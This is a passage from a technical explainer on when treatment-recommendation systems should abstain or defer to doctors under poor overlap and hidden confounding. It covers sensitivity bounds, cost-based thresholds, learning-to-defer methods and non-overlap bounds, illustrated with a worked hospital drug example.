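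*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* lists several things a team can do after the system abstains, such as consulting an expert, using a safe default treatment, collecting data on similar people or recording more confounders. The system should report why it abstained, because which of these helps depends on the reason.

| Reason | Possible message | What could help |
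|---|---|---|
| Too few similar cases | None of 200 similar patients took this drug. | A trial, or records from a hospital that prescribes differently |
| Unclear sign | Similar patients recovered about equally often with and without the drug. | More records of the same kind, or a choice based on side effects |
| Possible hidden confounding | Similar patients did better on the drug, but doctors may have given it to the stronger ones. | The doctor's own judgement of the patient's frailty |

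A doctor who sees only "no recommendation" might conclude that the two treatments are about equally good. That could be reasonable if the effect is too small for its sign to be clear, but it could be dangerous for an older patient with impaired kidneys.

### The combined rule

Gutman and colleagues combine a test of the propensity score with a test of the effect. Write η_l and η_h for the lower and upper propensity cut-offs, and [τ_l(x), τ_h(x)] for the effect interval. The system abstains if

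ê(x) < η_l, or ê(x) > η_h, or τ_l(x) ≤ 0 ≤ τ_h(x)

Otherwise it recommends the treatment that the estimated effect favours. The interval can allow for both statistical uncertainty and hidden confounding, each with its own setting. Gutman and colleagues recommend trying several values of each setting to see how they change the share of patients without a recommendation and the estimated outcomes of the rest. They point out that the statistical level need not be 95 percent, since a team may accept more uncertainty to make recommendations for more patients.

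A team can identify the reason for abstaining by computing the interval with and without an allowance for hidden confounding. If the interval includes zero even without the allowance, the sign of the effect is unclear. If it includes zero only with the allowance, the reason is possible hidden confounding. When the propensity score is outside the cut-offs, the system should report the lack of similar cases first, because both intervals depend on a model that has little evidence there. The rule also needs a distance test or similar check to exclude patients like the nine-year-old.

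### A threshold based on costs

A 95 percent interval is a convention, and the right level depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, H the harm it does if so, and c the cost of abstaining. Answering has an expected cost of pH and abstaining has a cost of c, so the system should abstain if

pH > c, or equivalently p > c/H

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can reject a case.

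Suppose a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm, and abstaining does 1 unit by delaying treatment and taking up the doctor's time. The system should abstain if the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. If uncertainty about the effect is roughly normal, with estimate τ̂ and standard deviation s, the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign is Φ(−|τ̂|/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

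| Propensity score | Estimated effect | Standard deviation | Chance of wrong sign | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.23 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 31% | 3.1 | Abstain: unclear sign |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.0003 | Abstain: too few similar cases |

Only the support test excludes the case with a propensity score of 0.01. A group of 200 such patients would include only about two who received the treatment, so the small standard deviation probably comes from the model's assumptions, as it could with the additive model described earlier. The cost calculation takes the standard deviation as given, so it doesn't correct for this error and makes the case look like the safest of the three.

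The threshold for abstaining also corresponds to an interval. With a normal distribution, an 80 percent interval just touches zero when the chance of the wrong sign is 10 percent. A 95 percent interval touches zero when that chance is 2.5 percent, so a team that abstains whenever this interval includes zero is implicitly treating a wrong recommendation as 40 times as bad as an abstention.

Recommending a harmful drug may be worse than failing to recommend a helpful one. Jesson and colleagues note that the threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If wrongly recommending the drug does 10 units of harm, wrongly advising against it does 4, and abstaining does 1, the system should recommend the drug only when the chance of being wrong is below 10 percent, and advise against it only when that chance is below 25 percent. It would then need stronger evidence to recommend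 the drug than to advise against it.

A fixed harm also ignores the size of the effect. An estimated effect of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 has the same 31 percent chance of the wrong sign as an effect of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, but a mistake would usually matter much less. If harm is proportional to the size of the effect, the expected loss from following the estimate is

s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |τ̂|/s

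and φ is the standard normal density. This gives 0.08 for the smaller effect and 0.79 for the larger one. With an abstention cost of 0.5 on the same scale, the system would answer the first case and abstain on the second.

### Widening the interval for hidden confounding

None of these calculations allows for hidden confounding. Sensitivity analysis does so by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding could be and working out which effects would be compatible with the records. *Quantifying Ignorance* uses the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment:

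1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given the features and the hidden factor) / (odds given the features alone) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For a patient with a propensity score of 0.5, Γ = 2 means that the true probability of treatment, given everything the doctor knew, was between 33 and 67 percent.

Half of the hospital's 400 younger patients with normal kidneys took the drug, and 70 percent of those recovered, compared with 60 percent of the others. We don't know how many of the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug. Ignorability implies that 70 percent would have and 30 percent would not. With Γ = 2, the share who would not have recovered could be anywhere from 15 to 60 percent, so between 40 and 85 percent would have recovered. Averaging this with the 70 percent among treated patients gives the whole group a recovery rate of 55 to 77.5 percent on the drug. The same reasoning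 gives 45 to 70 percent without the drug, so the effect is between 55 − 70 = −15 and 77.5 − 45 = +32.5 percentage points.

The next table adds statistical uncertainty by widening the interval by two standard errors at each end, much as *Quantifying Ignorance* does with the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

| Γ | 400 patients | 40,000 patients | Unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 to +19.5 | +9.1 to +10.9 | +10 |
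| 1.2 | −5.9 to +26.2 | +2.7 to +17.5 | +3.7 to +16.5 |
| 2 | −26.0 to +39.6 | −16.1 to +33.2 | −15.0 to +32.5 |

More records of the same kind make the two observed recovery rates more precise, but they don't show what would have happened to each group under the other treatment. For Γ = 2, even unlimited data leave an interval almost 50 points wide. Gutman and colleagues point out that recording the hidden factor could narrow it.

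A team can instead look for the smallest Γ at which the interval reaches zero, which in this example is 1.33 with unlimited data. A fairly small preference for stronger patients could account for the whole effect. Suppose the drug does nothing, and doctors gave it to 54 percent of the patients who were going to recover anyway and 43 percent of those who were not. Then 140 of the 260 patients who recovered would have taken the drug, as would 60 of the 140 who did not recover. That produces exactly the recorded recovery rates of 70 percent with the drug and 60 percent without it.

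Analysts can't determine the right value of Γ from the records. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) describes how to choose it as a matter of ongoing research and notes that analysts typically compare the hidden factor with recorded ones. In the hospital example, leaving out kidney function would give all younger patients treatment odds of 250/350, or 0.71. The true odds are 1 for those with normal kidneys and 0.33 for those with impaired kidneys, so the omission changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.1. If doctors think an unrecorded factor such as frailty matters as much as kidney function, Γ should be about 2, and the system should not recommend the drug to younger patients with normal kidneys.

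Ghoummaid and Shalit also mention that a team can tune this limit to reach a desired deferral rate. A limit chosen this way is convenient but no longer represents a judgement about confounding, so the team should not describe the recommendations as robust to confounding. Gutman and colleagues used a Γ of about 1.1 in their heart-failure study, which at a propensity score of 0.5 allows a true probability of treatment of only 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

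*Quantifying Ignorance* used simulations to test what happens if the assumed limit is wrong. The default in these simulations was not to treat. The error is 100 times the squared difference between the average outcome under the policy and the average outcome under the best possible policy.

| True Γ | Error assuming Γ = 1.6 | Error assuming Γ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.13 |

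In the simulation, assuming too little confounding did about ten times as much harm as assuming too much. This result depends on the default, leaving patients untreated, being fairly safe. If going untreated were often fatal, assuming too much confounding could do more harm.

Sensitivity bounds cannot replace a support test. *Quantifying Ignorance* shows that bounds from an earlier method become meaningless outside the data and where overlap fails, because they are calculated from an outcome model that has nothing to learn from in those regions. The paper therefore adds the disagreement between networks to the bounds. On a version of the IHDP benchmark with one confounder hidden, abstaining based on the combined interval led to fewer wrong recommendations than accounting for only one source of uncertainty. *B-Learner* (2023) introduces another way to estimate such bounds and repeats this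 test with the same rule of answering only if the interval excludes zero.

### Policies trained to abstain

The rules so far use thresholds that a team sets after fitting its models. Another approach is to train a policy with three options: treat, don't treat and abstain. Sawarni and colleagues do this by giving an abstention a reward equal to the average of the two potential outcomes plus a bonus p. The better treatment beats that average by half the size of the effect, so abstaining pays when

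|τ(x)| < 2p

With a bonus of 3 percentage points, for example, the policy gains from abstaining if the drug would change the recovery rate by less than 6 points. The bonus can also account for the possibility that outcomes have changed since the hospital collected its data. Sawarni and colleagues prove that protecting against a shift of size α in the outcomes is equivalent to setting the bonus p to α/2.

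Their algorithm does not need to estimate the effect for each patient:

1. Split the data in half. On the first half, find the policy with the best estimated outcomes among a chosen set, such as all small decision trees.
2. Collect the other policies that perform almost as well.
3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the second half, choose the changed policy with the best estimated outcomes, including the bonus.

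Like a Bayesian filter, this rule uses disagreement between plausible answers to decide when to abstain, but it counts only disagreement about which treatment to choose. If two policies imply very different effect sizes but recommend the same treatment, there is no need to abstain.

The guarantee assumes ignorability and strict overlap. It bounds how far the policy falls short of the best one. Apart from slowly changing terms, the bound is proportional to 1/(pnκ²), where n is the number of records and κ is the smallest propensity score allowed for either action. Lowering κ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times as large.

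The algorithm can also fail to abstain where overlap is missing. Suppose a propensity model gives the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys a score of 0.01 instead of zero. The basic version estimates outcomes by weighting the records of patients who received the recommended treatment. None of these patients took the drug, so a policy that gives it to them appears to produce no recoveries, compared with 60 percent without it. The near-optimal policies will therefore tend to make the same recommendation against the drug, and the system will not abstain. A second version, for estimated propensity scores, adds an outcome model, but its prediction for these patients on the drug is pure extrapolation. Both versions therefore need a support test first.

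### Policies trained to defer to a person

In learning to defer, the system also accounts for how well the person who receives the case is likely to handle it, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) identifies as the main difference from plain abstention. Developers of ordinary classifiers can train such a system on cases with known answers, but in treatment decisions nobody knows which action would have been best for a patient in the records.

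Ghoummaid and Shalit replace the missing answers with costs based on sensitivity bounds. Their method, CARED, gives each recorded patient three costs, where a higher outcome is better:

- **Recommend action a:** the upper bound on the outcome under the other action, minus the lower bound under a
- **Defer, conservative version:** the lower bound on the outcome under the action the doctor did not choose, minus the outcome that actually occurred
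- **Defer, optimistic version:** the same, but with the upper bound

The method then trains a classifier to choose the option with the lowest average loss for each kind of patient. For the hospital's younger patients with normal kidneys, Γ = 1.4 gives a recovery rate of 64.0 to 74.3 percent on the drug and 52.0 to 65.7 percent without it. The drug's effect is between −1.7 and +22.3 percentage points, so the interval rule would abstain.

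| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Recommend the drug | 1.7 |
| Advise against the drug | 22.3 |
| Defer, conservative version | −7.0 |
| Defer, optimistic version | 5.0 |

The conservative version defers, but the optimistic version recommends the drug. Both versions use the same records and value of Γ, so the decision depends only on how the team chooses to score the doctors' past decisions. Ghoummaid and Shalit say this choice should depend on the intended use.

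They argue that the interval rule may be suboptimal because it ignores the expert's strengths and weaknesses. They prove that CARED does better than either the expert or a model alone under certain assumptions about the bounds, and they report the same result in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, criticise CARED for using each patient's recorded outcome in the cost of deferral, because chance affects these outcomes and makes the training signal noisy. In the example above, the cost of deferring a treated patient is 100 points lower if that patient recovered. Their own method makes deferral more likely the more the ranges for the two outcomes overlap. With Γ = 1.4, the ranges share 1.7 points out of a combined 22.3, while with Γ = 2 they share 15 out of 32.5. The interval rule abstains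 in both cases, but this method gives the second a much higher probability of deferral. Li and colleagues report better results than existing methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data. However, their measure does not depend on how well the doctor did with similar patients, which was CARED's reason for learning a deferral policy.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) also uses the marginal sensitivity model. Li and colleagues describe Gao and Yin's method as minimising the worst-case risk over a set of possible weights, and warn that unstable weights can make its results vary widely. This is a particular drawback where overlap is poor.

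A fixed rule is easier to explain and change than a trained policy. If a hospital becomes short of staff, it can raise c and recalculate the threshold in a minute, whereas a policy trained for a particular value of c may need retraining. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, offer a compromise for settings where the right answers are known. They train a deferral score after fitting the model, and users can change the deferral rate by moving a threshold on that score.

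The trained policies for treatment decisions also need a support test, because the marginal sensitivity model in CARED and in Li and colleagues' method requires every propensity score to be strictly between 0 and 1. It is therefore reasonable to apply fixed support tests first and use a trained policy only for the cases that pass.

### When the person does no better

An obvious objection to all of these rules is that abstaining protects patients only if the person who takes over does better than the system would have done. The cost threshold derived above assumed that this person never makes a mistake. If the person is wrong with probability q, the system should abstain only if

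pH > qH + c

Take the case with a 31 percent chance of the wrong sign, and let H = 10 and c = 1. Answering has an expected loss of 3.1. If the doctor would be wrong 10 percent of the time, abstaining has an expected loss of 2, so the system should abstain. If the doctor would be wrong 25 percent of the time, the expected loss from abstaining rises to 3.5, and the system should answer. The two options are equal when the doctor would be wrong about 21 percent of the time.

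*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses a similar comparison. Its system subtracts a penalty for deferring from the expert's result, then defers if the probability that its own result would be worse than this adjusted one exceeds a safety threshold.

How likely the doctor is to do better depends on why the model abstains. Deferral is most clearly justified when the concern is hidden confounding because, as Ghoummaid and Shalit point out, the expert typically has access to the hidden confounders. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is frail even if the records don't show it. But the doctor may not use that information well, and may also be influenced by something irrelevant to the patient's health.

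If the sign of the treatment effect is unclear, the doctor may choose no better than the system. The loss from a wrong choice will be small if the two treatments have similar effects, but could be large if the interval for the treatment effect is wide.

If there are too few similar cases, the doctor may never have seen such a patient on the drug, and error rates can't be compared because the system's estimate of p can't be trusted. The argument for deferring is that usual practice has a known record. Sixty percent of the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys recovered without the drug, and deferring probably keeps that rate, while recommending the drug has no record. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that usual practice is best.

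Most evaluations assume that the doctor will handle a deferred case as doctors did in the past. Gutman and colleagues, Ghoummaid and Shalit, and Li and colleagues all use the recorded action and outcome for deferred patients. The assumption may be wrong if the doctors have changed, if the cases arrive in larger numbers, or if a doctor reads the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty-based rule may not get the best results from the doctor and model together, and suggest modelling the deferral decision directly.

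*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) argues that measuring a combined system's accuracy is not enough because it doesn't show the effect of introducing deferral. A combined system might be right 90 percent of the time because the model answers easy cases, even if the doctor does no better on the deferred cases than the model would have done. The framework treats deferral as an action with two potential outcomes, the result if the system defers a case and the result if it doesn't.

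To test whether a policy that abstains can improve on existing practice, Sawarni and colleagues propose replacing each abstention with a baseline policy's action and comparing the combined policy with the baseline on held-out data. They repeat the test for several values of the bonus p, correct for the number of tests, and accept a policy only if the lower confidence limit on its improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the procedure kept the false acceptance rate at or below the intended 5 percent. With 500 or fewer records, a simpler method without abstention performed better, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often. The simulations used known propensity scores, so they provide little evidence about records with poor overlap.

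A doctor with 50 deferred cases may make more mistakes per case than a doctor with five, which raises both q and c. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that defers to congested experts and learns when to do so from their feedback, which arrives late and only for some cases. If a hospital can't review every deferred case promptly, the team can raise the threshold for cases with an unclear sign. It should not relax the support test to save time. Cases that fail that test can go to usual practice without special review, but the system should still not give predictions for them.

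## What can be said about cases outside the region

When a system abstains on a patient, the team can still give a range for the effect, or include such patients in an average. The width of the range depends on what the team is willing to assume.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose an outcome always lies between 0 and 1. The data support predictions for 85 percent of people, and the average effect among them is 0.10. The other 15 percent never received the treatment, and their outcomes without it average 0.3. With the treatment, their average would have been somewhere from 0 to 1, so their average effect is between 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The average effect for everyone is then at least

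0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × (−0.3) = 0.085 − 0.045 = 0.04

and at most

0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.085 + 0.105 = 0.19

The treatment therefore helps on average, whatever its effect on the unsupported 15 percent. This conclusion depends on ignorability among the supported people but not on a model of the missing outcomes. The width of the range, 0.15, equals the unsupported share of the population.

For the 15 percent, the range runs from −0.3 to 0.7. Such a range is always 1 wide, and it always includes zero because the missing average could equal the observed one. Worst-case bounds can therefore never show whether to treat someone outside the supported region, even when they show that the treatment helps the population as a whole.

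In the hospital example, the 800 supported patients have an average effect of +6.25 points. Of the other 200, who are older patients with impaired kidneys, 60 percent recovered without the drug. The effect for those 200 is therefore between −60 and +40 points, and the average for all 1,000 is between −7 and +13. The drug helps on average unless fewer than 35 percent of the 200 would recover on it. A doctor who knows how the drug works may be able to judge whether a rate that low is plausible.

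### Non-overlap bounds

Real propensity scores are often extreme without being exactly 0 or 1. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, extend the same arithmetic to this case. They choose a cut-off c and treat two sets of outcomes as unknown: treated outcomes for everyone with a score of c or less, and untreated outcomes for everyone with a score of 1 − c or more. Write ψ(c) for the average effect when every unknown outcome counts as zero. Then

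ψ(c) − Pr(e(X) ≥ 1 − c) ≤ average effect ≤ ψ(c) + Pr(e(X) ≤ c)

In the example with 15 percent unsupported, ψ(c) is 0.04 and nobody has a score near 1, so the formula again gives 0.04 to 0.19.

Older bounds by Manski and Robins assume neither ignorability nor overlap. Each person's unobserved outcome could then take any possible value, so the bounds on the average effect always include zero. Susmann and colleagues still assume ignorability, so their bounds can exclude zero when the unsupported group is small compared with the effect in everyone else.

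Raising c widens the bounds but makes them easier to estimate. If 1 percent of patients have scores of 0.01 or less, setting c to 0.01 adds one percentage point to the width and removes every treated patient with a weight of 100 or more. The method tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. To allow for this choice, it widens all the intervals slightly, from the usual 1.96 standard errors to about 2.1 with 162 combinations of settings. The method also replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, because a tiny error in a score near c would otherwise move a patient from one group to the other. The gradual cut-off never counts a patient as better supported than the sharp one would, so it can widen the bounds but not invalidate them.

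Susmann and colleagues compared the bounds with a doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with propensity weights. In simulated datasets that had 500 cases and at least one weight above 100, the bounds were 0.23 wide on average and detected the effect 99 percent of the time. The doubly robust estimator's intervals were 1.65 wide and detected it 15 percent of the time. In samples of 100 that were not selected for extreme weights, the doubly robust estimator detected the effect 51 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the bounds.

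Their main application is right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to measure pressures. The data cover 5,735 patients at five American medical centres, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. The bounds imply that it lowered 30-day survival by 3 to 10 percentage points. The standard interval ran from −100 to 100 percentage points, the full range of possible effects, because a few patients had very large weights. The bounds were much narrower because those patients made up a very small part of the population.

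The next table gives 95 percent intervals for this and five other datasets, with outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The settings for catheterization differ slightly from those in the main analysis.

| Treatment and outcome | Cases | Non-overlap bounds | Standard estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, earnings | 445 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Quitting smoking, weight | 1,566 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
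| Small classes, maths scores | 3,781 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −1 to 1 |
| Legislator's race, reply to an email | 5,593 | −0.34 to 0.40 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Heart catheterization, survival | 5,735 | −0.11 to −0.03 | −1 to 1 |
| Defendant's sex, custody | 16,973 | 0.09 to 0.15 | −1 to 1 |

Where overlap was good, the bounds were almost as narrow as the standard interval. They were wider than the standard interval for the legislators, only 7 percent of whom were in the treated group. The class-size result is odd because that study assigned children to classes at random. Its extreme weights probably come from a few rare categories in the fitted propensity model, not from a real lack of overlap. The comparison also makes the bounds look somewhat better than it should, since few analysts would report an interval from −1 to 1. Most would trim the sample and answer a narrower question. Susmann and colleagues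 left trimming out of the comparison because they wanted the effect for the whole population.

The bounds do not account for hidden confounding. If doctors catheterized patients who were sicker than their 72 recorded features indicate, that extra sickness could explain some or all of the apparent harm.

A team with some knowledge of the unsupported group can replace the limits of 0 and 1 with narrower ones. If clinicians are confident that the untreated 15 percent would have had an average outcome between 0.2 and 0.5 with treatment, the overall effect is between 0.07 and 0.115. The narrower range comes entirely from the clinicians' judgement, so the team should report that judgement next to the result.

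### Limits on how fast effects change

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that similar patients have similar effects. If the effect changes by at most L per unit of distance, and x′ is a supported case at distance d from x, then

τ(x′) − L × d ≤ τ(x) ≤ τ(x′) + L × d

Suppose the effect is +10 points at age 70, the oldest age with good data, and can change by at most L = 1 point per year of age. At 75 the effect is between +5 and +15, and at 85 it is between −5 and +25. The effect is certain to be positive only before age 80. This range keeps widening with age until it reaches the limits set by the outcome scale, unlike the Gaussian process intervals described earlier, which have a maximum width set by the prior.

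If several supported cases are nearby, the effect must lie within all of their ranges. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this idea to bound how well a new decision rule would perform when it chooses actions missing from the records. Their formula for the bounds is quick to compute. In two partly simulated examples, the bounds contained the true value and were tighter than any bounds possible without the smoothness assumption. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* argues that these bounds rely on an accurate outcome model in the supported region, so errors in that model carry over into the unsupported region.

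The sensitivity approach instead splits the average effect into two parts. It uses a standard estimator where overlap is good, and for the remaining cases it finds an interval that holds for every pair of outcome functions with slopes of at most L. In practice this resembles matching, because the method fills in each missing outcome from the nearest cases that received the other action. It then widens the interval by the largest error that slopes of up to L could cause.

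To find a plausible L, it fits an outcome model to the supported region and calculates the slope between every pair of cases there:

|μ̂(xᵢ) − μ̂(xⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The method takes a high percentile of the slopes from each case to all the others, then sets L to the largest of these values across cases and both actions. Using the maximum slope instead of a percentile would let noise between two very close cases determine L. However, L depends heavily on the choice of percentile. In one simulation, the 80th percentile gave an L of about 5 and the 95th gave about 14. The paper calls committing to a single value "fundamentally untenable" and recommends raising L until the conclusion changes, then comparing that value with slopes in the supported region.

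With L at the 95th percentile, the combined interval reached its target coverage in the simulation, while coverage of the trimmed standard estimator fell sharply as the gap grew. A second test used data on 539 people from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. The records were sampled so that overlap was poor among people with the highest and lowest predicted effects. Across 100 runs in each setting, the interval for the gap always contained the true effect, and the combined interval again had valid coverage. The trimmed estimator missed the true effect more often as overlap worsened.

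These results are encouraging, but the setup partly guaranteed them. A trimmed estimator will miss the overall average if the people it drops respond differently. A 95 percent interval that always contains the true effect is wider than it needs to be. In both tests, the chosen percentile could be confirmed as high enough only because the true effect was known, which is never the case for a real gap.

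### Why nobody can check L in the gap

Records can show that a proposed L is too small, if outcomes in the supported region change faster than it allows, but not that it is large enough for a region with no recorded outcomes. In the hospital example, with the four groups at the corners of a square as before, the supported effects are +10, +10 and −5, and the steepest change between them is 15 points per unit of distance. The table shows what different values of L imply for older patients with impaired kidneys.

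| Assumed L | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 15, the steepest change in the records | −5 to +10 |
| 25 | −15 to +20 |
| 40 | −30 to +35 |

An L of 15 rules out the effects of −30 and +20, although models that predict them fit the records equally well. Setting L to 15 means assuming that nothing changes faster in the gap than outside it. That assumption is wrong if the hospital made its rule because the drug becomes dangerous in exactly these patients.

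L also depends on how the team measures distance, so it has the same problems already described for distance tests. If a team shows such a range to a doctor, it should state the assumption in clinical terms, for example that ten more years of age would change the drug's effect by at most 10 points.

### Simpler effect models where overlap is low

Overlap-adaptive regularization, the method of Melnychuk and colleagues, gives a single estimate for every patient and is designed to make that estimate more accurate. It works with two-stage learners. The first stage estimates the propensity scores and outcomes and turns each record into a pseudo-outcome, as conformal meta-learners do. The second stage fits a model of the effect to the pseudo-outcomes, which are very noisy at extreme propensity scores, so a flexible effect model can fit noise there.

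Ordinary regularization, which penalises complexity, applies the same penalty everywhere. It can be too weak where overlap is poor and too strong where it is good. Melnychuk and colleagues vary the penalty with the propensity score, and recommend

λ(x) = 1/(4e(x)(1 − e(x))) − 1

λ is 0 at a score of 0.5, about 1.8 at 0.1 and 24 at 0.01. One version hides features at random during training, each with probability λ/(1 + λ). Before any rescaling, this hides each feature 64 percent of the time for a patient with a score of 0.1 and 96 percent of the time at 0.01, so the model can't learn a detailed pattern for such patients. Another version adds random noise to the features, with more noise where overlap is lower.

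The method was tested against a constant penalty with the same average strength. Across 77 datasets from the ACIC 2016 competition, a version with the recommended penalty and a correction for errors in the propensity scores significantly outperformed the constant penalty in 57 percent of datasets when it added noise and in 70 percent when it hid features. For the other versions, the figure ranged from 8 to 77 percent. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the recommended penalty typically cut the error by a few percent, for example from 0.711 to 0.684, and by about 10 percent at most. These errors are averages over all test cases, so they don't show how much the estimates improved for cases with extreme propensity scores.

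The method works best if effects vary little where overlap is low. Melnychuk and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that simpler models are preferable where counterfactual evidence is missing. They add that doctors may already know the best treatment for patients with extreme scores, so the model should be more flexible for the other patients instead. But doctors may be relying on knowledge that patients with extreme scores respond unusually, in which case a simple model will be wrong about them.

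When the penalty is very heavy, the estimate approaches the average effect. For the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys, the estimate would move from the additive model's −5 towards the +6.25 of the supported patients, which would change the advice from against the drug to for it. The theory behind the method requires every propensity score to be above zero, which excludes this group.

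### Does a lower average error justify an individual prediction?

Reducing the average error outside the supported region is not enough to show that patients there are better off with a method's predictions than with none, because the average error tells us little about the error for any one patient. Suppose one model is wrong by 10 points for every patient in a gap, and another is wrong by 2 points for 90 percent of them and by 25 points for the rest. The second model has the lower root mean squared error, 8.1 against 10, but it gives one patient in ten a badly wrong prediction, and nobody can tell which patients those are.

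Nobody can calculate the average error in a real gap either, and the reductions above all come from simulated outcomes.

Estimates that are more accurate on average are still useful for decisions about a group. A hospital estimating how much of a drug to order needs a figure for every kind of patient, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It can use the regularized estimates for the order and continue to withhold individual recommendations. If a doctor has to choose a treatment immediately and asks for the model's best guess, the system should label it as a guess and include a note that no similar patient received the drug.

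### Changing the population or the question

Overlap weighting, described earlier for prediction intervals, avoids the gap by describing a different population. With weights of e(x)(1 − e(x)), the average effect becomes

E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) τ(X)] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))]

In the hospital example, patients with normal kidneys have a weight of 0.25, younger patients with impaired kidneys have 0.1875, and older patients with impaired kidneys have zero. The weighted effect is +7 points. Unlike trimming, weighting needs no cut-off, because the weights fall smoothly to zero.

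The result is precise because it gives almost no weight to patients whom doctors always treat the same way. Patients with impaired kidneys make up 40 percent of the hospital's records but only 20 percent of the weighted population, and all of those are under 70. A report of the +7 should therefore include a table of the weighted population's features. Susmann and colleagues suggest presenting weighted or trimmed effects as secondary results alongside their bounds. For heart catheterization, published weighted and trimmed estimates fall inside the bounds, so the three approaches agree.

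A team can also keep the population and change the intervention. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes two such approaches. Incremental interventions shift the existing pattern of treatment instead of giving everyone the same action, and feasible interventions replace a poorly supported action with a similar one that has more data. For example, the hospital could estimate what would happen if every patient's odds of getting the drug doubled. A propensity score of 0.5 would rise to 0.67 and a score of 0.25 to 0.4, but a score of zero would stay at zero, so the calculation doesn't use the missing effect. The expected result is 8.5 more recoveries per 1,000 patients. This estimate could help a hospital that is considering wider use of the drug under its current rule, but it can't help the hospital decide whether to change the rule.

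### Collecting data where the system abstains

To close a gap that a prescribing rule creates, somebody has to observe the missing action.

The sensitivity approach can help a team choose where to collect data. The width of its interval depends on the cases' features and treatments but not on their outcomes, so the team can calculate in advance how much a plan would narrow it. The paper simulates 500 cases with one feature between 0 and 1 and poor overlap in the middle and at both ends. One plan collects data in the middle, from 0.4 to 0.6, and another collects it at the ends, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. Judged by propensity scores, the plans are almost equally good, with the middle slightly better.

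| Plan | Width of interval for the remaining gap | Later coverage of a trimmed estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.100 | 5% |
| Both ends | 0.024 | 90% |
| Spread over the whole gap | 0.013 | 98.5% |

Collecting at the ends works better because the middle has data on both sides, which limits how far outcomes there can vary. The ranking was the same for every L tested in the paper. All three plans assume the team can assign treatments by coin toss.

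In *Causal-BALD*, Jesson, Tigas and colleagues (2021) study how to choose which patient's outcome to measure next. The patients have already received their treatments, but measuring each outcome requires something expensive or invasive, such as a biopsy.

An obvious rule is to pick the patient whose estimated effect is most uncertain. This fails where overlap is missing, because measuring another untreated patient reveals nothing about the outcome with treatment. Jesson and colleagues instead recommend choosing cases with a high value of

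Var(outcome under the action received) × Var(effect) / Var(outcome under the other action)

where each variance measures disagreement between draws from the model. The table uses variances close to those the hospital's records would give, in squared percentage points, and treats errors in the two outcomes as independent. The treated variance for the older patients is a made-up figure that stands for a lack of data.

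| Patient to measure | Action received | Other action | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, 70 or over, impaired kidneys | 12 | 324 | 336 | 12 |
| Untreated, under 70, normal kidneys | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Treated, under 70, impaired kidneys | 48 | 16 | 64 | 192 |

The obvious rule would choose the older patient, but even unlimited measurements of untreated patients could reduce the variance only from 336 to 324. The recommended rule chooses the treated younger patient, whose group has few treated records and many untreated ones for comparison. For the same number of measured outcomes, this rule gave more accurate effect estimates than selecting at random or by propensity score in tests on synthetic data, the IHDP benchmark and handwritten digits.

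Causal-BALD improves predictions near the edge of the supported region and is designed to ignore the gap beyond it. It also assumes ignorability, meaning no hidden confounding. Jesson and colleagues warn that hidden confounding could bias which patients the method selects and make the model less accurate for some groups.

They rule out assigning treatments because doing so could be too risky or even lethal. That is the right default for a structural gap, since a hospital that forbids a drug to certain patients usually expects it to harm them, and improving a model does not justify exposing them to that harm. A trial is easier to justify when informed doctors disagree about the best treatment, or when the gap comes from habit or from earlier trials that left a group out. Even then, the trial needs patients' consent, ethical review and a rule for stopping early.

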